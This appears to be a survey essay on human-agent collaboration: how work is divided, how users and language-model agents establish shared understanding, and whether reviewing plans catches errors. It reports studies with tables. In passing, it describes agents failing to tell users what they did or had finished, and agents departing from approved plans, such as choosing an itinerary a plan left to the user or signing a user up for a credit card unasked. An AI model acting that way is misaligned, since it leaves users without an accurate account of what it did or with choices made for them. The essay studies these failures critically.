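*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lets a user divide a plan with an agent step by step. It is a document editor for scientists with a built-in agent. The user highlights a question in their notes, the agent offers a few plans for answering it, and the chosen plan appears in the document as an editable list. A switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or the user. Cocoa chooses the initial settings, based on a study of nine doctoral students who wanted to keep the higher-level reasoning for themselves. The agent works down the list, pauses at each of the user's steps, and continues with whatever the user supplies. After seeing an early result, the user can rewrite or reassign the later steps.

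Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on open questions from their own projects, as well as an ordinary chat window that ran the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 against 3 on a five-point scale) and about as easy to use, and they rated the usefulness of the results at 3.5 for both. Of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa, they edited 28 and reassigned 15. Most of the researchers gave the agent even the steps that Cocoa had reserved for the user, some because they were curious about what it would do and one because time was short.

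Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week in their own research. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, including strategic decisions, experiments and close reading. One participant kept the last step, on the main innovation, because nobody had done it before and they didn't trust the agent with it. Seven volunteers are too few to show how common this change is, but their choices suggest that a single lab session is a poor predictor of how people will eventually divide the work.

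In *Magentic-UI*, a system built at Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a lead agent called the orchestrator makes the first division of the work. It writes a plan and assigns each step to a helper that browses the web, writes code or handles files. The user is also on its list of helpers, but the orchestrator is instructed to try the others first. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before work begins.

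After that, control can pass in either direction. The user can pause the agent, take over its browser to pick a different seat on a booking page, and hand the browser back. The agent can ask the user for help when it gets stuck, for example on a CAPTCHA. Magentic-UI also asks for approval before risky actions, runs several tasks at once, stores plans for reuse and lets the user trace how it reached an answer.

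Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a second language model playing the user:

| Set-up (agents running on GPT-4o) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% |
| Simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| Simulated user with a human-written plan for each question | 51.9% |

The last figure probably overstates the benefit of collaboration. In 18% of tasks, the system produced no final answer and the simulated user gave one instead. Those answers could account for most of the 21.6-point gain.

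Twelve real people also used Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. Many took over when the agent was slow or made a mistake, and a better model would make this less common. Others stepped in to make a choice themselves, follow up something that interested them or keep control of sensitive information, which they would still have reason to do with a better model.

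In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), the person and the agent divide the work as they go, with no steps assigned to either. They share a workspace, such as a travel plan or a data-analysis notebook, which either can change at any time, and they can message each other. The software alerts the agent when the shared work changes, a message arrives or nothing has happened for a while.

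In the main study, 99 people worked with an agent running on GPT-4o in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. They preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the related-work section of a paper. They were probably biased towards the joint result because they had helped to make it.

Tests with a simulated user give a less flattering picture. Pairs often wrote better travel plans than the agent alone but ran out of steps more often, and Shao and colleagues scored quality only for finished plans. Counting an unfinished plan as zero changes the result for one of these two models:

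| Model | Set-up | Plans finished | Quality of finished plans (0 to 1) | Quality with unfinished plans as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | With simulated user | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Alone | 99.0% | 0.577 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With simulated user | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.64 |

Real people avoided this problem by making sure every task got finished. But Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, such as agents not telling their users what they were doing or when they had finished. Newer models may communicate better.

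### Does working together beat the better party alone?

Beating the agent alone is an easy test if the person would have done better without it. Suppose the agent would score 80 on a task and the person 60. A pair that scores 75 has improved on the person, but the person would have done better to leave the job to the agent. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) puts this standard into a formula:

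U = CA − CD

CA is the team's performance compared with that of its best member. CD is the overhead of collaborating, including messages and extra mental load on people. The team is worth having only if U is positive.

Results from earlier AI systems were discouraging by this standard. Mozannar and colleagues point to many studies in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, because people relied on the AI too much or too little. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, combinations did worse than the better of the two parties. Mozannar and colleagues expect agents to differ from those systems, since agents can work for hours and change things in the world. But their own system, Magentic-UI, doesn't meet the standard on quality. It scores 51.9% on GAIA with a simulated user, while people score about 92%. The case for it is that it needs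 much less of a person's effort.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. It compares three ways of deciding how much stock to order, each starting from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. Either a person decided, a language model decided, or a person decided after seeing the model's advice. The person with advice averaged 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 averaged by the better of the other two. This is good evidence that a person and a model working together can do better than either alone, though the experiment covered only three versions of one task. When they worked together, the person always went last, so the experiment did not test other ways of dividing the work.

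In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and language models scored 87.8 on a creative search task. Groups made up of a single model averaged 64 to 65, and groups that mixed two models reached 72.8. To show that people and models do better together than either does alone, the mixed groups must also beat people working without AI, and these scores don't include that comparison.

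Joint work should do best when each party takes the part it is better at. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested whether a language model can divide work this way. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model decided which. The researchers varied whose route was shorter. Either one figure needed five moves and the other seven, or both needed five.

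Three models that solved nearly every maze alone almost always moved their own figure first unless the person's route was shorter, in which case they gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. A weaker model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone and gave the person about 60% to 65% of moves, regardless of whose route was shorter. So an agent may involve people often because it is weak, or rarely because it is right to work alone. The evidence is narrow because the people in all 480 games were four of the paper's authors.

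### What a playbook takes for granted

In the maze, the better party is the one with fewer squares to cross, and the model can tell which that is because it has the map. Similarly, Miller's planner can reject a distant target because it has figures for each aircraft's fuel. Miller also requires the supervisor to know the subordinate's limits and to give more detailed instructions when in doubt.

When a language-model agent takes on a new task, neither the user nor the agent knows how well the agent will do. The user doesn't know whether it can persuade a reluctant client to move a meeting, and the agent has no direct measure of its own ability to persuade. Magentic-UI's test shows how badly an agent can judge its limits. With the best-informed simulated user, it asked for help on 10% of questions and left the final answer to that user on 18%, but 48.1% of the answers were still wrong. So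 on at least a fifth of the questions, the system gave a wrong answer without asking for help or leaving the answer to the user. This happened partly because Mozannar and colleagues had told the orchestrator to ask only as a last resort. They chose that wording after informal use, since they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

Users learn an agent's limits by experiment. Eight of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study made some requests they weren't sure the agent could carry out, to see what would happen. Such a test is harmless if the user still has to approve a pizza order, but expensive if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

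The playbook transfers well to narrow, repeated jobs. A travel company could offer a "rebook my trip" play that starts only once the user has given a date, a latest arrival time and a price limit, and leaves the rest to the agent. Magentic-UI's stored plans partly do this. After the agent has booked a shuttle to work, the user can ask it to write down the steps, then correct them and have the agent run them again next week. A plan that has worked once is some evidence that the agent can do the job, unless the website has changed. But the 12-person study left this feature out, and an open-ended agent will keep getting requests that no stored plan covers.

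### Assigning work and negotiating it

To negotiate the split, either party must be able to propose one, refuse it, suggest another and reopen the question when something changes. Suppose the user tells the agent to get the client's agreement by mail. The agent answers that the client may not read the mail before the cheap fare expires, and suggests that the user phone while it looks for a seat it can reserve. The user can accept or overrule it. None of the systems described here has a procedure for such an exchange:

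| System | Who makes the first split | Who can change it | How the other party can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's playbook | Operator | Operator | The planner can report that no plan fits |
| Cocoa | Software, by default | User | The agent can only report that a step failed |
| Magentic-UI | Orchestrator | User, by editing the plan or taking over; orchestrator, by asking for help | The user can reject the plan |
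| Collaborative Gym | Nobody | Both, by acting | Either can send a message |
| The maze | Model | Model | The person can choose a different direction but can't hand back the turn |

Collaborative Gym allows the most negotiation, because the agent can raise anything in a message. In one session, the agent asked its user to narrow a literature search on a side topic, then did most of the searching and writing while the user reviewed the results. Shao and colleagues measure how evenly the user and agent take the initiative, but both can take it equally without discussing who should do which job.

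Baber and colleagues come closer to a design for negotiation. They propose that team members score each other on capability, predictability and integrity, and update the scores during a mission. If the others don't trust the most capable member, the job may go to the next best. Baber and colleagues suggest treating the result as a contract between the member who does a job and those it affects. They illustrate the idea only with four software agents exploring a simulated maze, so it is unknown whether a person would find such bargaining helpful.

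There are reasons to limit negotiation. Miller leaves responsibility and final authority with the supervisor, and an agent that disputed every step would soon take up more of its user's time than it saved. A fluent agent might also persuade its user to hand over a job that the agent does badly. The most promising arrangement probably lets the agent object and make a counter-offer but leaves the final decision to the user.

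An experiment could test whether that adds anything. Researchers would build planning tasks in which they know who is better at each part, as Li and colleagues did with the mazes, but the participants and the agent don't. For example, they might give the agent an outdated timetable for one leg of a trip, or brief the user on a client's habits. Every group would use the same model and tools where it had an agent at all, under one of five conditions:

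- **Person alone.**
- **Agent alone.**
- **Switches.** The user assigns each step, as in Cocoa.
- **Switches with warnings.** The agent also marks the steps it may do badly, but can't refuse them.
- **Negotiation.** The agent gives the same warnings, and can also refuse a step and propose a different split. The user decides.

The researchers would measure the quality of the work, the harmful errors and the minutes of attention each user gave, over several sessions so that people could get used to the agent. The condition with warnings is essential because users also learn about the agent's limits from an objection, and this alone might explain any improvement. Negotiation would be worth building if it beat switches with warnings for the same amount of attention, and also beat whichever of the person and the agent did better alone. If it did no better than the warnings, builders could mark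 the doubtful steps and leave out the negotiation.

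## Do users and agents understand each other's intentions?

Negotiating who does what depends on the user and the agent meaning the same thing by the same words. Even if they agree on a sensible division of labour, the agent could cancel Friday's meetings when the user wanted them moved.

### How people check that they have understood

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the theory of grounding in a 1991 chapter, *Grounding in Communication*. One person presents something, such as a request that a colleague clear their Friday. The colleague accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, such as saying "OK", repeating the request, or taking the next relevant step, like opening the calendar. If the colleague says "so I'll cancel everything", the first person notices the misunderstanding and repairs it by explaining that the meetings should move.

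People try to understand each other only well enough for the purpose at hand, and they spend no more effort than that takes. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Brennan co-wrote, gives two extremes. Air traffic control may need perfect accuracy, whereas strangers in a checkout line only need to be polite. By the same logic, an agent needs almost no confirmation before it reads a calendar but a good deal before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

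People minimise their combined effort, so one partner often does extra work to spare the other. The effort also depends on the medium, since a nod is enough to accept a statement face to face, but in a chat window somebody has to type the acceptance.

### Intent in both directions

Klein and colleagues drew on this theory when they asked machines to make their own intentions obvious and to model those of their partners. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, turn the idea into a procedure. Earlier methods usually assumed that one side was right, so either the robot learned from an expert or the person learned from the robot. Moorman and colleagues assume that each side starts with only some of the facts, and they try to minimise

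mismatch = d(what the person expects the robot to do, what the robot will do) + d(what the robot expects the person to do, what the person will do)

where d is the distance between two courses of action. In their example, a person and a robot prepare a dinner party. When the person does something that the robot's plan didn't predict, the robot describes what it expected and what it saw, and asks about the difference. A language model works out from the reply which facts either side was missing. If the robot was missing one, the software adds it to the robot's record and updates the model from which the robot plans. The robot then explains the change, and the person restates it.

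Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment but report no results. One clear advantage of their design over an ordinary chat is that a correction changes the record the robot plans from. If the robot announces that it now knows about a guest's allergy, its next plan should take the allergy into account, provided the language model translated the correction properly. A language-model agent can write "understood, no nuts" without updating any such record.

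### What language models do instead

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared people and models at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted the messages that asked a clarification question, which checks something already said, or a follow-up question, which asks for more about it. (A quick test is to put "OK" in front of the question. If that sounds odd, it is probably a clarification.)

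| Conversations | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 | Clarifications, people | Clarifications, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

The model asked less often in nearly every case, and it also asked in different places. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

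κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For clarification questions, the model's agreement with people averaged 0.002, which is practically chance. Two people given the same emotional-support conversations reached 0.48.

Part of the cause is how companies train models. They commonly adjust a model towards the replies that raters prefer, and a rater who sees a single reply tends to prefer an answer over a question. In one set of such ratings, 18.4% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model on these ratings, its agreement with people about when to ask questions fell as training went on. Earlier training on example conversations had not changed that agreement.

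Telling the model to ask more questions didn't fix this. When prompted this way, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, 1.5 times the rate for people, and its clarification questions agreed with people's slightly less than expected by chance.

These conversations were about feelings, grammar and charity, and the model never had a user of its own. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, therefore turned to logs of real use, from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. For comparison they used MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another the user. Their main findings were:

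- Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2%.
- Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models. In MultiWOZ the ratio was 1.7.
- The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for human assistants.
- Corrections and rephrasings made up about 23% of users' turns with the models, and about 7% with human assistants.

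The comparison with human assistants undermines the often-quoted low clarification rate as a sign of trouble. An assistant who clarifies in 2% of turns can be doing fine if those are the right turns. The amount of repair is a better sign, and it shows that misunderstandings persisted. On WildChat, 12% of opening turns signalled a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the next would too was 30%. The requests also differed between the collections, so some of the gap between human assistants and models may exist because people brought the models harder or vaguer requests.

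Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from about 1,700 real opening messages. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% on it, below the 33% expected from random choice, and they almost never asked a question when the test called for one. However, the test determines when a model should ask by using a program that predicts what the user would do next, and that program was only modestly better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One of the prompts is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a user might be quite happy with a short list of causes. The low scores show that these models rarely asked, but they are weaker evidence of how often the models should have asked.

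Zeng and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on a task that psychologists have used since the 1980s. A director describes 12 pictures of baskets, and a matcher uses the descriptions to put the same pictures in the director's order. The pair repeats the task four times. Because the baskets have no obvious names, two people typically try several descriptions before settling on one they can reuse. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for one of the baskets. There were 89 pairs, with a person or the model in either role.

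| Director | Matcher | Accuracy over four rounds | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Rose from 80% to over 90% | Fell steadily |
| Model | Model | Fell from 92% to 77% | About three times as many words at first, with no fall |
| Model | Person | Started at 85%, then fell by about 15 points a round | Twice as many words as two people, with no clear fall |
| Person | Model | Lowest at the start, with no improvement | Highest of all |

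The model didn't build on the earlier conversation, although it had access to all of it. As director, it added new descriptions for baskets the matcher had already identified, and sometimes described them in the wrong order. Some human matchers asked it clarifying questions at first and then gave up.

Zeng and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning to keep replies quick, which may explain much of the fall in accuracy. When two copies of the model ran with reasoning on, they scored between 92% and 100% in the last round, though each reasoning setting had at most two runs. These pairs still stayed wordy, so the failure to become more efficient looks more robust than the fall in accuracy.

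### What the user leaves out and what the agent leaves out

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) group the ways a user and an agent can lose common ground into twelve challenges. The examples here are from the Friday task.

| Direction | What has to get across | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | The goal | "Clear" means move, and the agent cancels |
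| User to agent | Preferences | The user hates early trains but hasn't mentioned it |
| User to agent | Feedback for next time | The user complains about a 6 a.m. train, and the agent can't tell whether this covers every trip |
| Agent to user | What it can do | The user doesn't know that it can send mail |
| Agent to user | What it is about to do | It buys a non-refundable ticket without warning |
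| Agent to user | What it is doing now | The client has refused to move, and the agent is already comparing trains |
| Agent to user | Side effects | Moving a meeting emails every guest |
| Agent to user | Whether it reached the goal | "Friday is clear" means that nobody has answered yet |
| Both | How the user can check | The agent reports the client's consent without showing the reply |
| Both | Consistency | It asks about the lunch one week and not the next |
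| Both | Level of detail | The one update that matters arrives among thirty others |
| Both | Which past exchanges count | It applies a rule about lunches that the user dropped months ago |

Clarification requests deal mainly with the top two rows. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that books a flight and also signs its user up for a credit card, because the card makes the flight cheaper. The user would not learn about the card from questions about dates and airlines, however many there were. The agent has to volunteer that information, because the user doesn't know a sign-up is possible and so can't ask about it.

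An agent can also fill a gap without asking. If a user wants the top papers by "Peter Clark" and there are several, the agent can pick the one in the user's own discipline. When the guess is right, the user has no extra work. Bansal and colleagues based their list on their experience of building agents and on earlier literature, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Missing requirements in software tasks

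Researchers have tested clarification most directly in coding, because a program can check the result. They usually start from a complete task, remove part of it and see whether the agent asks for what is missing. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a language model to make clear coding problems vague, in one version by deleting the specific logic of the algorithm. It then instructs the agent to ask whenever a request is ambiguous. This measures how well an agent asks when told to, which is easier than noticing the ambiguity unprompted.

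*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods letting the model decide whether to ask the user a question often miss necessary ones. Its own method generates many possible questions, then filters for those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions per task, it beat three other methods on agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller GPT model.

The score in that comparison was F1, which penalises both missed and needless questions. Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which address a gap. It has found 75% of the gaps (its recall), and 60% of its questions were useful (its precision). F1 combines the two:

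F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

An agent that asked about everything would have perfect recall and a poor F1.

A good F1 score doesn't guarantee a working program. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, reveals requirements gradually, inspects the work and asks for revisions until the agent has heard the whole task. The final tests are the same as for the original task. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as when they got all the requirements at the start. Failing to draw out information was rarely the only reason for failure. Agents also introduced bugs, forgot requirements and broke working code as feedback accumulated, so asking better questions would recover only part of the loss.

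A simulated user can also make an agent look more capable than it is. If it has seen the finished solution, it can answer any question precisely, which real users often can't do. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) never shows its simulated user the solution or the tests for a task. People who type one line to a coding agent have usually written no specification, but *Dialogue SWE-Bench* points out that an earlier study of clarifying questions, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, still gave the agent a written one and used conversation only to fill its gaps.

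Training on ratings seems to have discouraged models from asking questions, so several groups are trying to train them to ask again. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) adds a classifier that judges whether a coding request is clear, and a second model that writes a question if it isn't. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to improve the questions. Shaikh and colleagues' log study similarly used a program that predicts from the opening message whether a user will run into trouble. They used its predictions to decide when to prompt a small open model to ask, and the model scored 54% on their test, about double the larger models' scores. But the same kind of program had selected the test's questions, which gave the method an advantage.

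### When to ask and when to act

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, addressed this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the lead. The rule is to ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of interrupting:

ask if (1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of the question. Suppose a wrong ticket costs $60 and a question takes $5 worth of the user's time. If the agent is 85% confident that the user wants the Thursday train, the expected loss is 0.15 × $60 = $9, so it should ask. At 95% the expected loss is $3, so it should buy the ticket without asking. Asking and buying without asking have the same expected cost at about 92% confidence.

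That break-even point depends on the stakes. If a wrong calendar change costs $6 to undo, the agent should ask only when its confidence is below about 17%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) puts a simpler version of the rule in a prompt. The agent rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. An agent that used one threshold for everything would either ask too often about calendar entries or too rarely about tickets.

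The rule fails if the agent's confidence is wrong:

| Stated confidence | How often it is right | What it does | Average cost per booking | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | Asks | $5.00 | $9.00 |
| 95% | 95% | Acts | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| 95% | 70% | Acts | $18.00 | $5.00 |
| 85% | 99% | Asks | $5.00 | $0.60 |

Over 100 bookings, the overconfident agent in the third row loses $1,300 more than one that always asks. An overcautious agent loses less each time, but its user will probably stop reading the questions.

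An agent also needs to distinguish its more reliable judgments from its less reliable ones. Mirsky and colleagues point to research that separates how confident someone sounds from how well they can tell their right judgments from their wrong ones. For example, an agent that is right 85% of the time and reports 85% confidence every time asks the user about every booking, which costs $500 per hundred bookings. A second agent is right just as often, but it accurately reports 98% confidence on half the bookings and 72% on the rest. It acts on the first half without asking, at an expected loss of $60, and asks about the other half for $250, which saves the user $190.

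There is a further assumption in the rule, which is that the answer settles the matter. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) finds that a model can receive the right information, acknowledge it, and still produce an answer based on its earlier reading. If q is the chance of getting the booking right after the user has answered, the agent should ask only if

(q − p) × L > c

At 85% confidence, an answer that raises the chance of success only to 92% saves 0.07 × $60 = $4.20, which is less than the $5 cost of asking. A model that uses answers badly should therefore ask less often, or preferably its builder should fix that problem before adding more questions. Builders can also lower the cost of asking, c, by having the model ask short, specific questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tries prompts that tell the model to ask one concrete question and discourage it from repeating itself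 or listing every possible meaning first.

### What a question does to the person who answers it

Horvitz's rule treats the user as a source of information, but answering a question may also change how carefully the user checks what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people working through everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered, and answered the other half at once. Each person saw three answers, two of which each broke one of the requirements listed on the screen. For example, someone who said they wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan that respected this but took two weeks, when the requirements allowed only one.

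| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant's answers fitted people's preferences better after it asked questions. But people also accepted more faults, which the better fit doesn't explain. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a fault on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% for a fault on another topic. They also felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. People seem to have taken a question about installation as a sign that the assistant had dealt with installation.

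The experiment isolates a side effect of asking and doesn't show that asking does harm overall. The faults never concerned what the person had just said, and two in three answers were faulty, far more than anyone would tolerate from a real product. The size of the effect can be included when calculating whether an agent should ask or act. If one booking in ten has an unrelated fault, and users accept 13 percentage points more of those after a question, asking adds an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.13 × $60, or about 80 cents. That barely matters for a ticket. If the fault can lose a $5,000 contract, the added cost is $65, and the agent should show the user what still needs checking.

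### Why a fluent restatement proves little

Many agents begin by restating the task, for example as "You'd like me to clear your Friday and rebook your train." When a person repeats an instruction, it at least shows that they heard it. A language model's restatement is weak evidence of understanding, because models can easily repeat text. The user also can't tell from this restatement whether the agent plans to move Friday's appointments or cancel them.

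In Zeng and colleagues' transcripts, human matchers usually answered a description with "got it" or "done". The model repeated the whole description, down to the small loop handles near the rim, whether or not there was any doubt. Sometimes it asked for confirmation and still chose the wrong basket after the director appeared to clear up the confusion. In the chat logs, Shaikh and colleagues also found that models acknowledged too much, which gave users a false sense of being understood.

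A restatement, like a plan preview, is only text, and the agent's later tool calls can differ from it. The dinner-party robot's explanation and plan, by contrast, come from the same record.

Restatements can still be useful if they are specific enough to be wrong. If the agent says "I'll move three meetings to next week, keep the lunch and look for trains on Thursday evening", the user can object to any of the three plans. A builder can also store "keep the lunch" as a constraint that the harness checks before each calendar change, which gives the user evidence that doesn't depend on the model's wording.

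### What would settle whether agents can ground

Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean a practical alignment between person and agent, without claiming that agents understand as people do. Under that definition, an experiment can show whether users and agents understand each other's intentions. The basket task rightly measures whether pairs become more accurate and need less effort as they go on. But mistakes in the task have no consequences, and few people use agents to sort pictures.

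A better test would have the same person and agent handle a series of related jobs over several weeks, such as rearranging a working week and booking the travel. The researchers would give each person private facts that the agent needs, such as that a client hates video calls. For some jobs, they would give the agent all the information it needs, so that it has no reason to ask questions. Halfway through, they would change one fact. Each agent would run with the settings that ordinary customers get, since the reasoning setting seems to have mattered with the baskets.

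Three comparisons are necessary. The first is with a human assistant working through the same chat window, which would show how many clarifying questions and corrections the jobs need. MultiWOZ showed that they need fewer than one might think. The second is with an agent that receives all the facts at the start, which would separate failures to gather information from failures to carry out the job. The third is with an agent that loses its memory after each job, since users learn to give better instructions and that alone could make later jobs go more smoothly.

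Before each important step, the researchers would also ask the person what they expect the agent to do, and have the agent record what it expects the person to accept. This would measure the two distances in Moorman and colleagues' formula on real work. Agents that establish common ground with the person should need fewer words over the weeks without making more mistakes, do better than otherwise identical agents that forget, and act on the changed fact in every later job where it applies. If an agent restates the change perfectly but still books the video call, its restatements shouldn't count as evidence of common ground.

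## Does reviewing a plan before execution catch errors?

A plan preview is a longer restatement that comes at a useful time, before the agent has moved a meeting or spent any money. Builders who offer one assume that users will notice errors in the plan. The experiments only partly support that assumption, and the oldest suggests that a ready-made plan can also lead people to consider fewer options.

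### Pilots and a computer that proposed routes

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather on a desktop planning system. The pilots had flown airliners for 9,300 hours on average. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, altitude and arrival time.
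- **Constraints.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The pilot had both tools, but the computer had already proposed a route when the case opened.

The automatic version is the closest to a plan preview. In the first of four cases, a line of storms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north of it. In each of the constraints and automatic groups, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which ran close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose that route, and six stayed further away. Four pilots in the sketching group worked out routes on both sides of the storm, but none of the other 20 pilots did.

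Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" a shallow explanation for this. Participants who sketched their own route had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the map, saw how near the next leg came to the storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

The computer's route was reasonable in that case but poor in the third, where it treated forecasts as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe Texas thunderstorms that might have grown together. Four pilots in the automatic group chose this route, as did three in the constraints group and one sketcher. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, another report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan.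 With ten pilots in each group, though, a gap of four to one would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group, so they did check. But several rejected the western alternative because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then returned to the computer's route without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the route he had rejected.

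Planning without a proposal also had drawbacks. In the second case, four sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds.

### From approved text to tool calls

In a language-model agent, a plan preview typically works like this:

1. The harness sends the user's request to the model with an instruction to write a plan, and holds back any tool that changes something.
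2. The model writes the steps, and the harness shows them to the user.
3. The user accepts the plan, edits it or asks for another.
4. The harness adds the accepted plan to the text it sends with each model call.
5. The model turns each step into one or more tool calls, and the harness executes them.
6. If a result doesn't fit the plan, the model may change the remaining steps, with or without asking the user.

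The user approves the plan at the third point, but the agent decides what it will actually do at the fifth and sixth. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) prints plans beside the tool calls that followed, and the two differ in several ways.

The steps in a plan leave details open. One plan included the step "Book outbound flight ticket", and the agent's tool call specified economy class, which neither the plan nor the request had mentioned. Another plan put two currency trades into a single step, and the agent made only the first. A plan for a trip to Japan required the agent to ask the user to choose an itinerary, but when the plan ran automatically, the agent made the choice itself and picked the wrong one.

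### What happened when people reviewed plans

He and colleagues recruited 248 people online to test how much reviewing helps. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo did six everyday tasks in a simulation. In a pilot study, nine people rated relying on the agent as riskier for currency trades, a credit-card repayment and a television repair than for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

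Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could check each action during execution, and approve it, comment on it or replace it. Others could do both or neither. The table gives the share of correct outcomes:

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan (1 to 5) | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
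| Credit card | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who only reviewed the plan did worst on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. Reviewing the plan clearly helped only with the currency trades, where the agent could not succeed unless someone split the faulty step, and even there most people failed to fix it. With the alarms, editing damaged a plan that was already correct. Checking the execution helped most with the Japan trip, where people could stop the agent from choosing the wrong itinerary.

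Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome. The flawed plans looked sound because they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Letting people edit plans didn't make them better at judging them. In every condition, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time.

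A weakness of that measure is that it compares trust with the researchers' rating of the plan rather than with the outcome. The flawed credit-card plan succeeded in 78% of automatic runs, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. When nobody could step in, 81% of people trusted the Japan plan. The measure counts them as right, although the plan succeeded only 6% of the time.

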